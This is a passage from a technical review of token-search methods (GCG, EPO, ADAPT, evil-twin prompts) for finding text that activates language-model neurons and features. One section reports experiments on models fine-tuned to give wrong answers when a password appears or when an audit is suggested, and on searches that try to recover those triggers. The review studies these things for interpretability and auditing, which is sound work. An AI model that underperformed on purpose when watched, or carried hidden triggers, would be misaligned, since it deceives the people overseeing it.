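For a feature that was active on animals, the search settled on "animal" after about 500 steps, with "Anim" and "rabbit" gaining weight before that. A feature for digits and number words gave "number", and one for Chinese text gave the Chinese word for "Chinese". For mammals the result was "mamm", although the vocabulary contains "mammals". These problems are easier than exciting a neuron in BERT because the search has to find only one token. Related labels also probably lead to similar predictions, so a mixture of them can guide the search toward the right one.

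Schulz and Fallows tested only features they had made up, with activations of 0 or 1, and tuned the settings for each one. The method failed on a palindrome feature because Llama couldn't recognize palindromes even when given the correct label. The results also depend on the text the method starts from. When that text contained few animals other than mammals, the search labelled the mammal feature "animal", because using the broader word added almost no errors.

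## Why optimized prompts read as gibberish and what the gibberish contains

Nobody would write most of the prompts that token searches find, but these prompts can still include the words that determine what the model does. There is a good argument for expecting optimization to produce unnatural prompts, although it applies to images as well. The experimental evidence is largely against the claim that such prompts are uninformative.

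### The rarity of fluent text

Fluent texts are a tiny fraction of all token sequences, and a language model's probabilities limit how many there can be. If a 12-token text has a cross-entropy below 6 per token, the generous threshold that Thompson and colleagues used, the model assigns it a probability above e⁻⁷². Probabilities add up to 1, so at most e⁷² texts, or about 1.9 × 10³¹, can meet this threshold. There are 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ sequences of 12 tokens, so fewer than one in 10²⁵ is fluent.

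Fluent text is rare, but a search could still find it if the inputs with the highest activations all happened to be fluent. The activation would have to favour fluent text enormously to make up for its rarity. Even if fluent texts were a million times more likely than other sequences to excite a unit strongly, the unnatural sequences that did so would still outnumber the fluent ones by at least 10¹⁹ to 1, and the objective doesn't steer the search away from them.

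Photographs are just as rare among all possible grids of pixels, which is why unregularized ascent produces noise. Rarity therefore explains why image and text searches both need a prior, but not why priors have worked better for images.

*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) tests what a prior contributes. It takes the answer to a trivia question, such as "Roger Federer", and searches for a prompt that makes a small Llama model produce it. The full objective has two parts, as it does for images of a chosen class. The first, ln P(a | q), increases as the prompt q leads more reliably to the answer a. The second is the prior, ln P(q). Most prompt searches maximize only the first part. On 371 answers, a token search that did this often made the model far more confident of the answer than the real question did, but its prompts were much less fluent.

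Adding ln P(q) to the objective favors fluent prompts, but it wasn't enough to prevent gibberish when the search started from random tokens. One resulting prompt was "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". The same search produced much more fluent prompts when it started from a question that a second model had generated from the answer. The researchers' own method also starts from such a question, then makes random edits and accepts or rejects each one so that prompts appear in proportion to P(q | a). For Federer it found "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", which is clumsy but readable. A language model acting as judge preferred this method's prompts for 329 of the 371 answers, though the competing prompts all came from searches that started from random tokens.

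Nando Tezoh and colleagues attribute the gibberish to the missing prior, but their results suggest this is only part of the cause. A search with the right objective still got stuck among unnatural prompts unless it started near fluent text.

### Unreadable prompts with ordinary effects

To find out whether gibberish can do the work of normal language, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable prompts with the same effect as readable ones. They had a language model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 responses to an ordinary prompt p*, then searched for another prompt p that made those responses as likely as possible. They measured the remaining difference as

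d = average of [ln P(response | p*) − ln P(response | p)]

This is an estimate of the KL divergence, which is zero when both prompts lead to the same responses with the same probabilities.

For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with d = 3.7. GPT-4's reconstruction of the prompt from the same 100 responses was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with d = 19.4. A typical response was therefore about 40 times less likely after the gibberish than after the original prompt, and about 270 million times less likely after GPT-4's fluent question. The question's d was presumably so high partly because it doesn't specify two ways.

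Across 100 prompts, the search beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. Penalizing improbable text made the twins more fluent but usually less accurate. The version without the penalty came closer to the original in 70% of comparisons.

The twins also worked on other models. GPT-4 rated how well each response answered the original prompt, and on 13 of 14 models more than half of the twins got the top rating. The share was 75% for Gemini Pro, 71% for Vicuna-7B and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku. This makes it unlikely that the prompts merely exploit a quirk of Vicuna. However, all the twins started as readable guesses from GPT-4, and the words left from those guesses may explain much of why the twins work on other models.

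Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, partly controlled for words that survive from the original text. They shuffled the words of a short text, inserted exclamation marks, and optimized the result until two models could reconstruct the original from it. Then they gave the string to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions about it in plain English. Some texts described invented things, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and others were simple maths problems.

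| Text the model received | Correct on invented facts | Correct on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Optimized gibberish | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |

The optimized strings look worse to a person than the shuffled words, but they worked much better as prompts, so the search must have added something the shuffled words lacked. The strings still depended on the original words, since they worked much less well when Duan and colleagues excluded those tokens.

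The rest of the input can also make up for an unreadable instruction. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that language models often translate correctly even when the instruction is too garbled for people to read. But the names of the two languages and the sentence to translate were intact, and those may be enough for a model to translate correctly.

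### Keywords, fillers and the last token

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) examined what optimized prompts contain. The researchers collected 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made Pythia-6.9B produce a chosen continuation exactly. One prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among fragments and symbols and ended in "they", which the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues."

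When the researchers deleted tokens one at a time, they could shorten 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens, without changing the continuation. Part of the gibberish is therefore padding, probably because the search has to fill ten places even when fewer tokens would produce the same continuation. They could almost never delete the last token, which usually leads naturally into the continuation, as "they" leads into "attack".

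They then tried replacing each remaining token with 10,000 common ones. Some tokens were keywords, which only a few related tokens could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others were fillers, which they couldn't delete but could replace with many unrelated tokens. Occasionally a replacement changed the continuation sensibly. After they replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto", the model called a city the largest in Canada instead of Arizona. But replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation made up only about 3% of cases.

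These results seem to conflict with the 2023 experiment, in which Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word. This disrupted the twins more than it disrupted ordinary prompts, which suggests that even the strange tokens matter. Both results can be right if many tokens can replace a filler token but the unknown-word marker can't.

The strings are also more than lists of keywords, because the order of their tokens matters. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled every token except the last, the overlap with the original continuation fell to 0.06, on a scale where 1 means identical. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) reports that in a different set of gibberish prompts, each token is easier to predict from the one before than in random strings, but harder than in natural text.

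Ordinary sentences behave in much the same way. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages without changing how the model continued them. What remained was often a string of disconnected words. Because so much of a normal sentence has little effect on the model's output, a search that optimizes for that output is under little pressure to produce normal sentences.

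To test whether people can find the important tokens, the four researchers labelled them by intuition. The tokens they considered important had a median of 2 possible substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. This suggests that intuition can help, but the researchers were experts and could see the continuation as well as the prompt. Someone interpreting a unit has only the string. Deleting one token at a time and remeasuring the activation would still help that person separate the likely keywords from the padding.

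### Similar outputs from different activations

Evil twins match ordinary prompts in their effect on the output, but feature visualization is about units inside the model. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) compared the activations that the two kinds of prompt produce in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart with high accuracy from a small number of activations.

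They also converted each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for a prompt and its twin were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers, and became similar again in the last few. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar pattern in GoogLeNet, where optimized images and photographs activated the layers similarly only in the last third of the network. A string can therefore reproduce a model's normal output while activating different units in the middle layers, where researchers often look for features.

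It is less clear whether models process gibberish differently from ordinary text. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) suggests that models have developed a distinct pathway for it. In its example, a prompt containing "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" was better than one containing "belongs to the continent of" at getting the model OPT-1.3b to name the right continent. But when Melamed and colleagues (2025) set to zero the activations that differed most on average between optimized and ordinary prompts, both kinds of prompt suffered about equally in most layers. This favours a shared pathway, although the experiment tested only those activations.

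### Distorted pictures and broken sentences

An optimized picture can be unnatural and still easy to interpret. If it shows a dog with too many eyes and the wrong colours, the texture of the fur or the shape of the muzzle may still suggest a dog. In a broken sentence, single words may survive without the order and grammar that connect them. Duan and colleagues removed the noise from one of their garbled maths problems, which left "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He". A reader can tell that Brandon sold geckos, but not in which year he sold twice as many.

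There is good evidence that people can read unnatural pictures, since these helped participants choose the right photograph in experiments by Borowski and colleagues. The evidence that people can find keywords in unnatural strings is weaker. The explanation in terms of shape, order and grammar is an intuition. To test it, researchers would have to distort pictures and sentences by the same amount, and it isn't obvious what that would mean.

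The comparison also favors images, because the recognizable dog comes from a search with a prior. Without one, an optimized image looks mostly like noise, whereas the prompt about autoimmune disease was optimized without a fluency penalty and still contained two words that reveal its topic. Text may well be more legible than images when neither search uses a prior.

Word fragments and odd symbols only partly explain why optimized prompts are hard to read. In the 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories with a vocabulary of whole words. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the search found a string that starts "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat", which is no easier to interpret even though the words are familiar. The optimized prompts also relied on tokens that are rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues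 suggest that the model may have learned these tokens poorly, which would give the search a stronger signal.

A prompt's relevance to the task doesn't determine its effect either. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes irrelevant prompts, generated by a language model, that steer another model's answers on a benchmark. Most of them work poorly on other models and benchmarks, and in that respect they are less like ordinary instructions than many evil twins are.

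### Units for pictures and words

The gap may also exist because features of language are too abstract to visualize, whatever the search and the prior. CLIP provides a partial test because it combines an image network and a text network, which OpenAI trained together on pictures and text from the internet. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) found units in the image network that respond to one concept in several forms, including one that responds to both pictures of Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

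Other CLIP neurons respond to regions of the world, famous people or religious imagery. According to OpenAI's post on these neurons, the team could readily interpret most neurons in a mid-sized CLIP model using feature visualization and top-activating dataset examples. It is unclear how much the optimized pictures contributed on their own. Still, a region of the world is no more concrete than many features of a language model, and gradient ascent on pixels can produce useful pictures for it. Abstract content alone therefore can't explain why the method fails on text.

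This case is compatible with a narrower version of the explanation. CLIP's image network takes only pixels as input, so it receives the word "spider" as letter shapes, and most of its concepts have a typical appearance. A unit that responds to negation, or to the phrase "for example", has no obvious picture except the words themselves. Goh and colleagues also struggled to get feature visualization working on the largest CLIP models, for reasons they couldn't identify, so the method isn't guaranteed to work even on image networks.

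CLIP's text network would allow a closer comparison. A researcher could pick a unit in CLIP's image network and one in its text network that respond to the same concept, then optimize pixels for the first and tokens for the second. Another option is to use a language model that can be given images. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that a model trained only on text has neurons that respond to particular image content. In principle, gradient ascent could optimize an image's pixels to activate such a neuron. A readable picture would be good evidence that the obstacle is the tokens rather than the neuron's content. An unreadable picture would be harder to interpret, because the problem could be in the network that converts images for the language model.

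## Searching over tokens with a fluency constraint

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Melamed and colleagues found their evil twins with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search over real tokens that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG never feeds the model a mixture of tokens, so no activation gets lost in converting the result to text. It uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to try, then runs the model to measure what each swap really does. To maximize an activation, it repeats four steps:

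1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current prompt. This gives the estimated effect of every possible swap.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the highest estimates.
3. Make a batch of new prompts, each of which replaces the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on the whole batch and continue with the prompt that has the highest activation.

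The search is greedy because it always continues with the best prompt in the batch, and it changes one position (coordinate) at a time. The target can be any number that has a gradient. For example, *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes running 3,000 steps of GCG to find a text whose CLIP vector matches that of a given image.

Measuring the candidates makes up for some errors in the estimates. In the earlier example with three tokens, a search that relied on the estimates alternated between A and C. GCG could try both B and C from A, measure changes of +0.6 and −0.6, and move to B. But it never tests good swaps outside the shortlists, and it tests only a few of the swaps on them. For a 12-token prompt with k = 512, the shortlists contain 6,144 of the roughly 600,000 possible swaps, and a batch of 32 prompts tests about one in 190 of those.

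GCG also doesn't optimize for natural text. Cardoso and colleagues describe its usual output as gibberish that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues extended GCG into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which penalizes improbable text. It maximizes

L(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t)

where f(t) is the unit's activation on the prompt t, H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy per token, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. At λ = 2, a swap that raises the cross-entropy by one nat is worthwhile only if it raises the activation by more than 2.

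The best value of λ depends on the unit, since some units have much larger activations than others, and on how much strangeness a reader will put up with. EPO therefore searches with several values at once. It keeps a population of prompts, one for each value. For Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues used eight values from 0.1 to 10, each almost twice the one before. A run goes as follows:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
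2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of L, including the cross-entropy term, and shortlist 512 tokens per position. Make 32 children, each with one swap.
3. Run the model on all 256 children and record their activations and cross-entropies.
4. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the child with the highest L. The same child may fill several places (the search worked much worse when every place needed a different child).
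5. Every 30 steps, pick a λ at random between 0.667 and 6, keep only the best prompt for that λ, and discard the others.

Discarding most of the population worsens the results at first, because a single prompt has to cover the whole range from fluent to strongly activating. But within ten steps, the population is usually better across that range than it was before the restart. GCG is the special case of this method with one prompt and λ = 0.

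A run of 300 steps tests 76,800 prompts, about an eighth of the number of neighbours a single prompt has, and takes about 200 seconds on one GPU. The model that measures cross-entropy doesn't have to be the one under study, as long as both use the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that larger models produced prompts that were easier for people to understand, though they used Pythia-12B for both purposes in their experiments.

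They also applied EPO to the model's output, where the effect of a swap is easy to see. They maximized the lead of "dog" over the highest-scoring alternative as the next token, and rejected any prompt that contained "dog" because the search otherwise often just repeated the word. After "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a", "dog" was 1.58 behind. Replacing the final "a" with "your" put it 0.97 ahead. The swap increased the perplexity from 72 to 91, which adds 0.23 nats per token to the cross-entropy, so the gain outweighed the fluency penalty at every λ they used.

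### Along one trade-off curve

A run produces a series of prompts, from fluent ones that activate the unit weakly to strange ones that activate it strongly. The series is called a Pareto frontier, or trade-off curve, because for each prompt in it, the search found no other prompt that was both more fluent and more activating. The table shows five prompts from the curve for a neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B.

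| Prompt | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| STV is the best format on TV, the radio and | 30 | 3.41 | 0.13 |
| OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and | 49 | 3.88 | 2.10 |
| Theater® is the latest hit on TV, streaming online or | 73 | 4.29 | 2.90 |
| Museum™ is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | 148 | 5.00 | 3.18 |
| UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA | 3,596 | 8.19 | 3.54 |

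Of these five, the STV prompt has the highest L at λ = 10, the Theater® prompt at λ = 1, and the UCLA prompt at λ = 0.1.

The STV prompt mentions television but hardly activates this neuron. The activation jumps once the prompt contains "newest hit" and "streaming online", while the perplexity stays below 50. After that, new names and adjectives raise the activation gradually. Between the Museum™ prompt and the UCLA prompt, the text becomes incoherent, and perplexity rises by a factor of 24 while activation rises by only 11%. The search can therefore get most of the activation it can achieve on this neuron from readable text.

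The unreadable prompt is still related to television. The CW and ABC are American networks, and "24" and "USA" could be a series and a channel. The prompt contains none of the advertising language of the fluent prompts, which makes it less likely that the neuron responds only to slogans. But neither kind of prompt shows whether the neuron responds to television in general or to something narrower, such as lists of places to watch a programme.

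For some neurons, the curve is more informative than any single prompt. The prompt "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un" is fluent but uninformative by itself. However, all seven prompts on its curve contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", so the neuron may have something to do with phrases like "has not escaped entirely unscathed". This evidence is weaker than it seems because all seven prompts come from one run. After a restart, every new prompt descends from a single survivor, so the prompts may share words only because they inherited them. Finding the same phrase in several independent runs would be better evidence.

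Thompson and colleagues also tested each token individually by trying 32 promising replacements and measuring how far the activation fell. If even the best replacement lowers the activation sharply, the exact token matters. A neuron in layer 2 depended mostly on tokens near the end of the prompt, whereas the television neuron depended much more on earlier ones.

### Sixty searches for one neuron

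Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "for example" neuron, each time starting from different random prompts. The highest activation found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6, so at least one run found no reasonably fluent prompt that activated the neuron. A researcher who ran the search only once could easily have missed what the neuron responds to.

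The good runs found prompts that are both natural and highly activating. "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, slightly below the average for passages of this length in the Pile. Other prompts contained "ejemplo" (Spanish for "example") or misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample". The strangest ones combined several phrases for the same thing. A prompt that ended in "for EX'd example" reached an activation of 8.85, and one that ended in "example f.ie." reached 7.43.

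Thompson and colleagues interpret these combinations as a sign that the neuron detects several phrases and responds more strongly when more than one is present. People rarely write two such phrases in a row, so a corpus would hardly ever show this. Optimized text therefore has an advantage for someone who wants to know how the neuron computes its activation.

To compare the two kinds of evidence, they ran the model on 500 million tokens of the Pile and kept the 64 passages that activated the neuron most. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the optimized prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the corpus passages. At higher cross-entropies, the search reached activations that had no counterpart in the corpus. (One scan of the corpus can serve thousands of units, while each unit needs its own search.)

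Higher activations didn't make every neuron easier to understand. For one neuron in layer 3, the best corpus passage had an activation of 4.6, and EPO again found prompts with higher activations. But those prompts contained words for components such as "nodal" and "subsystem", numbered list items, and the word "depending", with no obvious connection between them. The search succeeded, and the neuron was probably just polysemantic.

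These are two neurons that the researchers chose to study. A broader test used 50 random directions in activation space at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. Some directions are much easier to activate than others, so Thompson and colleagues put them on a common scale. For each direction, they measured the activation a on 1,024 random prompts, calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and expressed every result as

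z = (a − μ)/σ

"Fluent Dreaming for Language Models" compared EPO's prompts with the passages that most strongly activated each feature in 100 million tokens of the Pile. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest activations. The corpus passages did slightly better than the optimized prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, although the two distributions were broadly similar. The limit didn't apply to the corpus passages, which gave them a small advantage because a few of them exceed it.

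EPO's advantage over the corpus on random directions therefore came from unnatural text. EPO beat the corpus on the "for example" neuron even at ordinary cross-entropies, but the results on random directions suggest that this neuron was a favourable case. Random directions also needn't correspond to any feature, so the test measures how well the search works, not whether anyone can learn from the prompts.

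### EPO on SAE latents

Thompson and colleagues expected their method to be more useful on units that each respond to one thing, and researchers tried it on SAE latents later in 2024. Cardoso and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as moderately interpretable. On latents of GPT-2 Small and a small Gemma model from Google, most prompts were what one would expect from the latents' dataset examples. The prompts changed the interpretation of one latent, which had seemed to respond to prohibitions but whose optimized prompts were mostly about meetings.

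Those experiments also showed a weakness in using cross-entropy to measure fluency. With no context for the first token, the model gave high probabilities to fragments such as "increa" and "maneu", so the fluency penalty favoured prompts that began with them. Putting the usual opening of a chat before every prompt solved the problem.

*ContextBench* ran a larger comparison on 205 latents from Gemma and Llama models. For each latent and method, it took the highest activation among prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes texts that repeat one word, and the upper limit excludes gibberish. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of the latents, mainly because most of GCG's prompts were above the upper limit. EPO also beat the top-activating dataset examples on 95.1% of the latents.

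However, the upper limit of 9 on cross-entropy is lenient. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, so the UCLA prompt would have passed if it had been measured with Pythia-12B. The benchmark used different models and longer texts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of EPO's winning prompts may well be hard to read. In a small check, people's ratings of fluency agreed closely with cross-entropy (a correlation of 0.94). This supports using cross-entropy to rank texts by fluency, but it doesn't show at what cross-entropy text becomes gibberish, or whether a reader can identify the latent from a fluent prompt.

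For at least some latents, optimized prompts improved on existing descriptions. The dataset examples for one latent suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO and its variants got higher activations with famous people from the past. Another latent's description was misleading, and the optimized prompts showed that the latent mostly responded to the number "1".

### Words that a single swap can't reach

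EPO gets stuck on words made of several tokens, and its fluency penalty can make this worse. When a search builds "marzipan" from two tokens, swapping in the first may not raise the activation, and it makes the text less natural. The swap then makes L worse, even though the complete word would improve both of its terms.

*ContextBench* fine-tuned models to give wrong answers to science questions whenever a password appeared in the prompt, then used EPO and GCG to search for prompts that made wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered the one-token password "flower" in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither ever recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Part of a password has no effect on the answers, so the search doesn't favor prompts that contain only part of it.

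The choice of target matters a great deal. In another experiment, a model gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it, and EPO failed to find such prompts by maximizing the wrong answers. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to detect the trigger in the model's activations and used the classifier's direction as the target. EPO's prompts now produced the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. An internal direction can presumably respond to partial signs of an audit, which lets the search improve a prompt gradually. But the researchers needed examples of the trigger to find that direction, so this method can't discover an unknown trigger.

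### Beam search

A search can also work without gradients. Beam search, for example, keeps a fixed number of prompts, called the beam. At each step, it extends every prompt by one token in several ways, sampling the new tokens from the model's next-token predictions. It then measures the activation on each extended prompt and keeps those with the highest activation for the next step. Beam search is fast because a single run of the model on a prompt provides both the activation and the predictions for the next token.

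Because the model assigns a high probability to each new token, the prompts start out fairly natural without any penalty. But measuring the activation at the last token creates a different weakness. Suppose a latent responds only to "foo" in a certain context. Adding any other token moves the measurement away from "foo", so the search keeps appending "foo" and never goes back to improve the context before it.

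### ADAPT

ADAPT (Cardoso et al.) uses beam search to find starting prompts, then improves them with swaps. The beam search starts from 5,000 single tokens and builds prompts of up to ten tokens. It can insert tokens in the middle as well as append them, which avoids the problem with "foo". The search runs as three separate groups, and each group passes its best prompts to the next stage, whatever their length.

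The next stage has 25 steps. At each one, ADAPT chooses at random between GCG swaps, which use the gradient, and swaps that replace a token with one the model predicts at that position. Prompts compete mostly within their own group, because otherwise small variations of one prompt would soon take over. ADAPT reserves two places for each group's best prompts and gives the remaining places to the candidates that improve most on their group's previous best, up to a limit per group.

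ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, but it is mild and comes late. A candidate's score is

f(t) − λₛ · max(0, H(t) − c)

where c is the cross-entropy up to which a prompt incurs no penalty. The weight λₛ depends on the step s. It stays near zero early on, then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a maximum of 3.

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and a beam search on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled both common and rare latents, including some that respond to a single token and some that respond to long passages. The table shows, for each pair of methods, the share of latents on which the first method reached a higher activation than the second.

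| Pair of methods | Latents on which the first did better |
|---|---|
| ADAPT and beam search | 84.0% |
| ADAPT and EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT and GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG and EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG and beam search | 56.4% |
| Beam search and EPO | 50.2% |

GCG did better than beam search in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, and the two methods often failed on different latents. This helps explain why a combination works well in every layer. There were few latents on which GCG succeeded and ADAPT didn't, where success means ranking among the five most activating dataset examples.

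In this comparison GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of the latents, whereas in *ContextBench* EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. The main reason for the difference is that Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations, so a prompt could win even if it was gibberish. EPO was also at a disadvantage because GCG improved six prompts independently and reported the best, while EPO's six prompts competed with one another and tended to become variations of the same prompt. In addition, EPO ran for only 50 steps, compared with 300 in the original experiments. The results show that EPO is inefficient if a researcher wants only a high activation and has little time, but Thompson and colleagues didn't design it for that purpose.

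ADAPT can also maximize two latents at once. Simply adding the activations might lead to a prompt that excites only one of them, so Cardoso and colleagues combined them as

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)¹⁰

For a = 10 and b = 0 this gives 10, but for a = b = 5 it gives 5,120. With one latent for the Marvel films and another for magnets, the search found a prompt containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character). Not every pair works, because two latents that each respond to a different single token can't both be highly active at the same position.

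### How well the gradient ranks tokens

GCG relies on the gradient to put good swaps on the shortlist. To test how well the gradient does this, Cardoso and colleagues revisited saved GCG runs for 50 latents. At each stage of a run, they generated 64 new swaps from a shortlist of the 1,024 top-ranked tokens and another 64 by sampling from the model's predictions. They measured the effect of every swap and recorded the gradient rank of those that raised the activation.

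Within the shortlist, improvements were spread almost evenly across the ranks, but the largest came disproportionately from the top. The gradient is therefore a poor guide to whether a swap will help, though it does occasionally rank an exceptionally good one highly.

The swaps that came from the model's predictions revealed a different kind of error. Many of the helpful ones used tokens that the gradient had ranked in the middle of the vocabulary or near the bottom, so GCG would never have tried them. Those near the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient seems to undervalue systematically. But when Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, helpful swaps were more common among the highly ranked tokens, so the gradient is better than no guide.

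The starting prompt matters too. For 50 mostly difficult latents, they ran GCG several times each from a prompt the model had written and from a prompt of random tokens. The model's prompt led to the higher activation in 62% of comparisons. This is only modest evidence for natural starting prompts, particularly since these two prompts had been the best and the worst of six in the main experiment.

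*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) also starts from real text, but because a well-formed starting text makes it likely that the result will be close to fluent. Its search looks for small changes that make a text harder to translate, keeping a beam of 50 texts and using gradients to shortlist 200 swaps. Starting from real text works when the aim is to alter a given text, but for an unknown unit, a researcher would first need a text reasonably close to what the unit responds to.

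### Whether fluency makes prompts easier to interpret

Thompson and colleagues argue that fluent text is so rare that a search for activation alone ends in gibberish. A fluency penalty is meant to prevent this. *ContextBench* adds that fluent prompts are more likely to occur in real use and reveal more about how a model works. Cardoso and colleagues question whether this reasoning applies to SAE latents, and tested two possible benefits of the penalty.

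The penalty may help the search itself by keeping it out of local optima among unnatural prompts. They added it to GCG with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 and ran the search on the 50 difficult latents. Higher weights led to lower activations, which is good evidence against the idea, at least for a penalty that applies from the start. ADAPT's penalty comes later, when the search may already have found what the latent responds to.

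The other possibility is that the penalty makes prompts easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, scored prompts for 60 latents from GCG, GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and ADAPT, without knowing which method produced each prompt. A score of 3 meant the pattern made sense to someone who knew the latent but wasn't evident from the prompt alone. A score of 4 meant the pattern was clear but differed from the dataset examples, for instance by being in another language. The raters agreed reasonably well (Krippendorff's α was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

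GCG prompts with higher activations tended to be more readable, with a correlation of 0.645. Nearly all the prompts whose activations exceeded those of every dataset example were interpretable, even without a fluency penalty. Adding the penalty did not significantly change the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than those from GCG with or without it.

The correlation is the most encouraging result so far for optimized text. For images, Nguyen and colleagues found that higher activation didn't make a picture more recognizable. The difference may come from how often the search succeeds. Gradient ascent on an image almost always finds something that strongly activates the unit, so a little more activation makes no difference to a viewer. A token search often fails to find the feature, so its final activation mostly indicates whether it found the right words. If it did,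 a reader can usually pick them out of the gibberish.

But along with the prompts, the raters saw an explanation of each latent and its top-activating dataset examples, an advantage that a researcher studying an unknown unit wouldn't have. Someone who already knows that a latent responds to magnets will notice "magnetism" in a string of fragments, but might settle on a different word if they had only the string. The ratings therefore show that the prompts contain the right pattern, but not that people could discover it from the prompts. The image experiments were a harder test, because participants had to use the pictures to predict how a unit would respond to new photographs. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test with optimized text.

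The evidence against the penalty is also limited because the raters saw only prompts produced with a penalty weight of λ = 1, and the effect of that weight depends on the size of the activations. If a latent reaches 100, going from gibberish at 9 nats to fluent text at 4 nats improves the score by only 5, so the search will accept almost any gibberish that raises the activation by more than 5%. Activations are typically much larger in later layers, which supplied most of the latents in this test, so a weight of 1 may have been too small for many of them. Larger weights lowered the activation, but the raters never saw the prompts they produced.

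ADAPT also uses a prior. Its starting prompts and about half of its swaps come from the model's predictions, so it favours probable text even before the penalty takes effect. Its higher ratings could come from this preference, from finding higher activations, or from both, and the experiment can't separate them. The ratings do suggest that it matters how a prior enters the search. A prior that proposes likely tokens can help the search find the feature, while a penalty only rejects some of what the search has found.

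Fluent prompts are still more likely to occur in real use. A prompt that ends in "example f.ie." is easy to interpret and shows how the neuron combines phrases, but the model will almost never receive such a text. Researchers therefore need natural text to find out which inputs activate the neuron in practice.

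## Using a language model to write text that activates a feature

A fluency penalty uses a language model only to reject unnatural text that a search has already produced. The model can also write the candidate texts, and researchers then choose which to keep by measuring how strongly each one activates the unit. Because the model writes readable text, the difficulty is getting that text to activate the unit.

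### A distribution over texts

One way to combine the two is to give every text x the probability

p(x) ∝ p_LM(x) · exp(β f(x))

where p_LM(x) is the probability that the language model assigns to the text, f(x) is the unit's activation, and ∝ leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the unit pulls. At β = 0, the formula describes ordinary text. At β = 1, raising the activation by 3 makes a text about 20 times as likely. As β grows, the text with the highest activation takes nearly all the probability, whether or not it is fluent.

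The formula has the same two parts as the one for images of a chosen class, and Nando Tezoh and colleagues sampled their trivia prompts from a distribution of this form. EPO, the gradient search with a fluency penalty, is also closely related. For a text of n tokens, ln p_LM(x) is −n · H(x), so

ln p(x) = β f(x) − n · H(x) + constant

Dividing by β gives EPO's objective with λ = n/β. For a 12-token prompt, λ = 2 corresponds to β = 6.

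EPO looks for the single most probable text at each β, whereas sampling returns many texts in proportion to their probability. Suppose a polysemantic unit has an activation of 4 on texts about football, which make up 1% of ordinary text, and 6 on texts about chess, which make up 0.01%. Samples about football outnumber those about chess by about 14 to 1 at β = 1, but chess outnumbers football by about 4 to 1 at β = 3. Sampling at several values of β could reveal both features, while the text with the highest activation would show only chess.

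Nobody can sample from this distribution exactly, because the missing constant is a sum over all possible texts. A researcher could have the language model write a large batch of texts, compute f(x) for each one, and pick from the batch with probabilities proportional to exp(β f(x)). But if the unit responds to one text in 100,000, most batches of a few thousand contain no text that activates it.

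### Guiding each token

A language model writes one token at a time, so a researcher can also intervene at every token. The exact rule is

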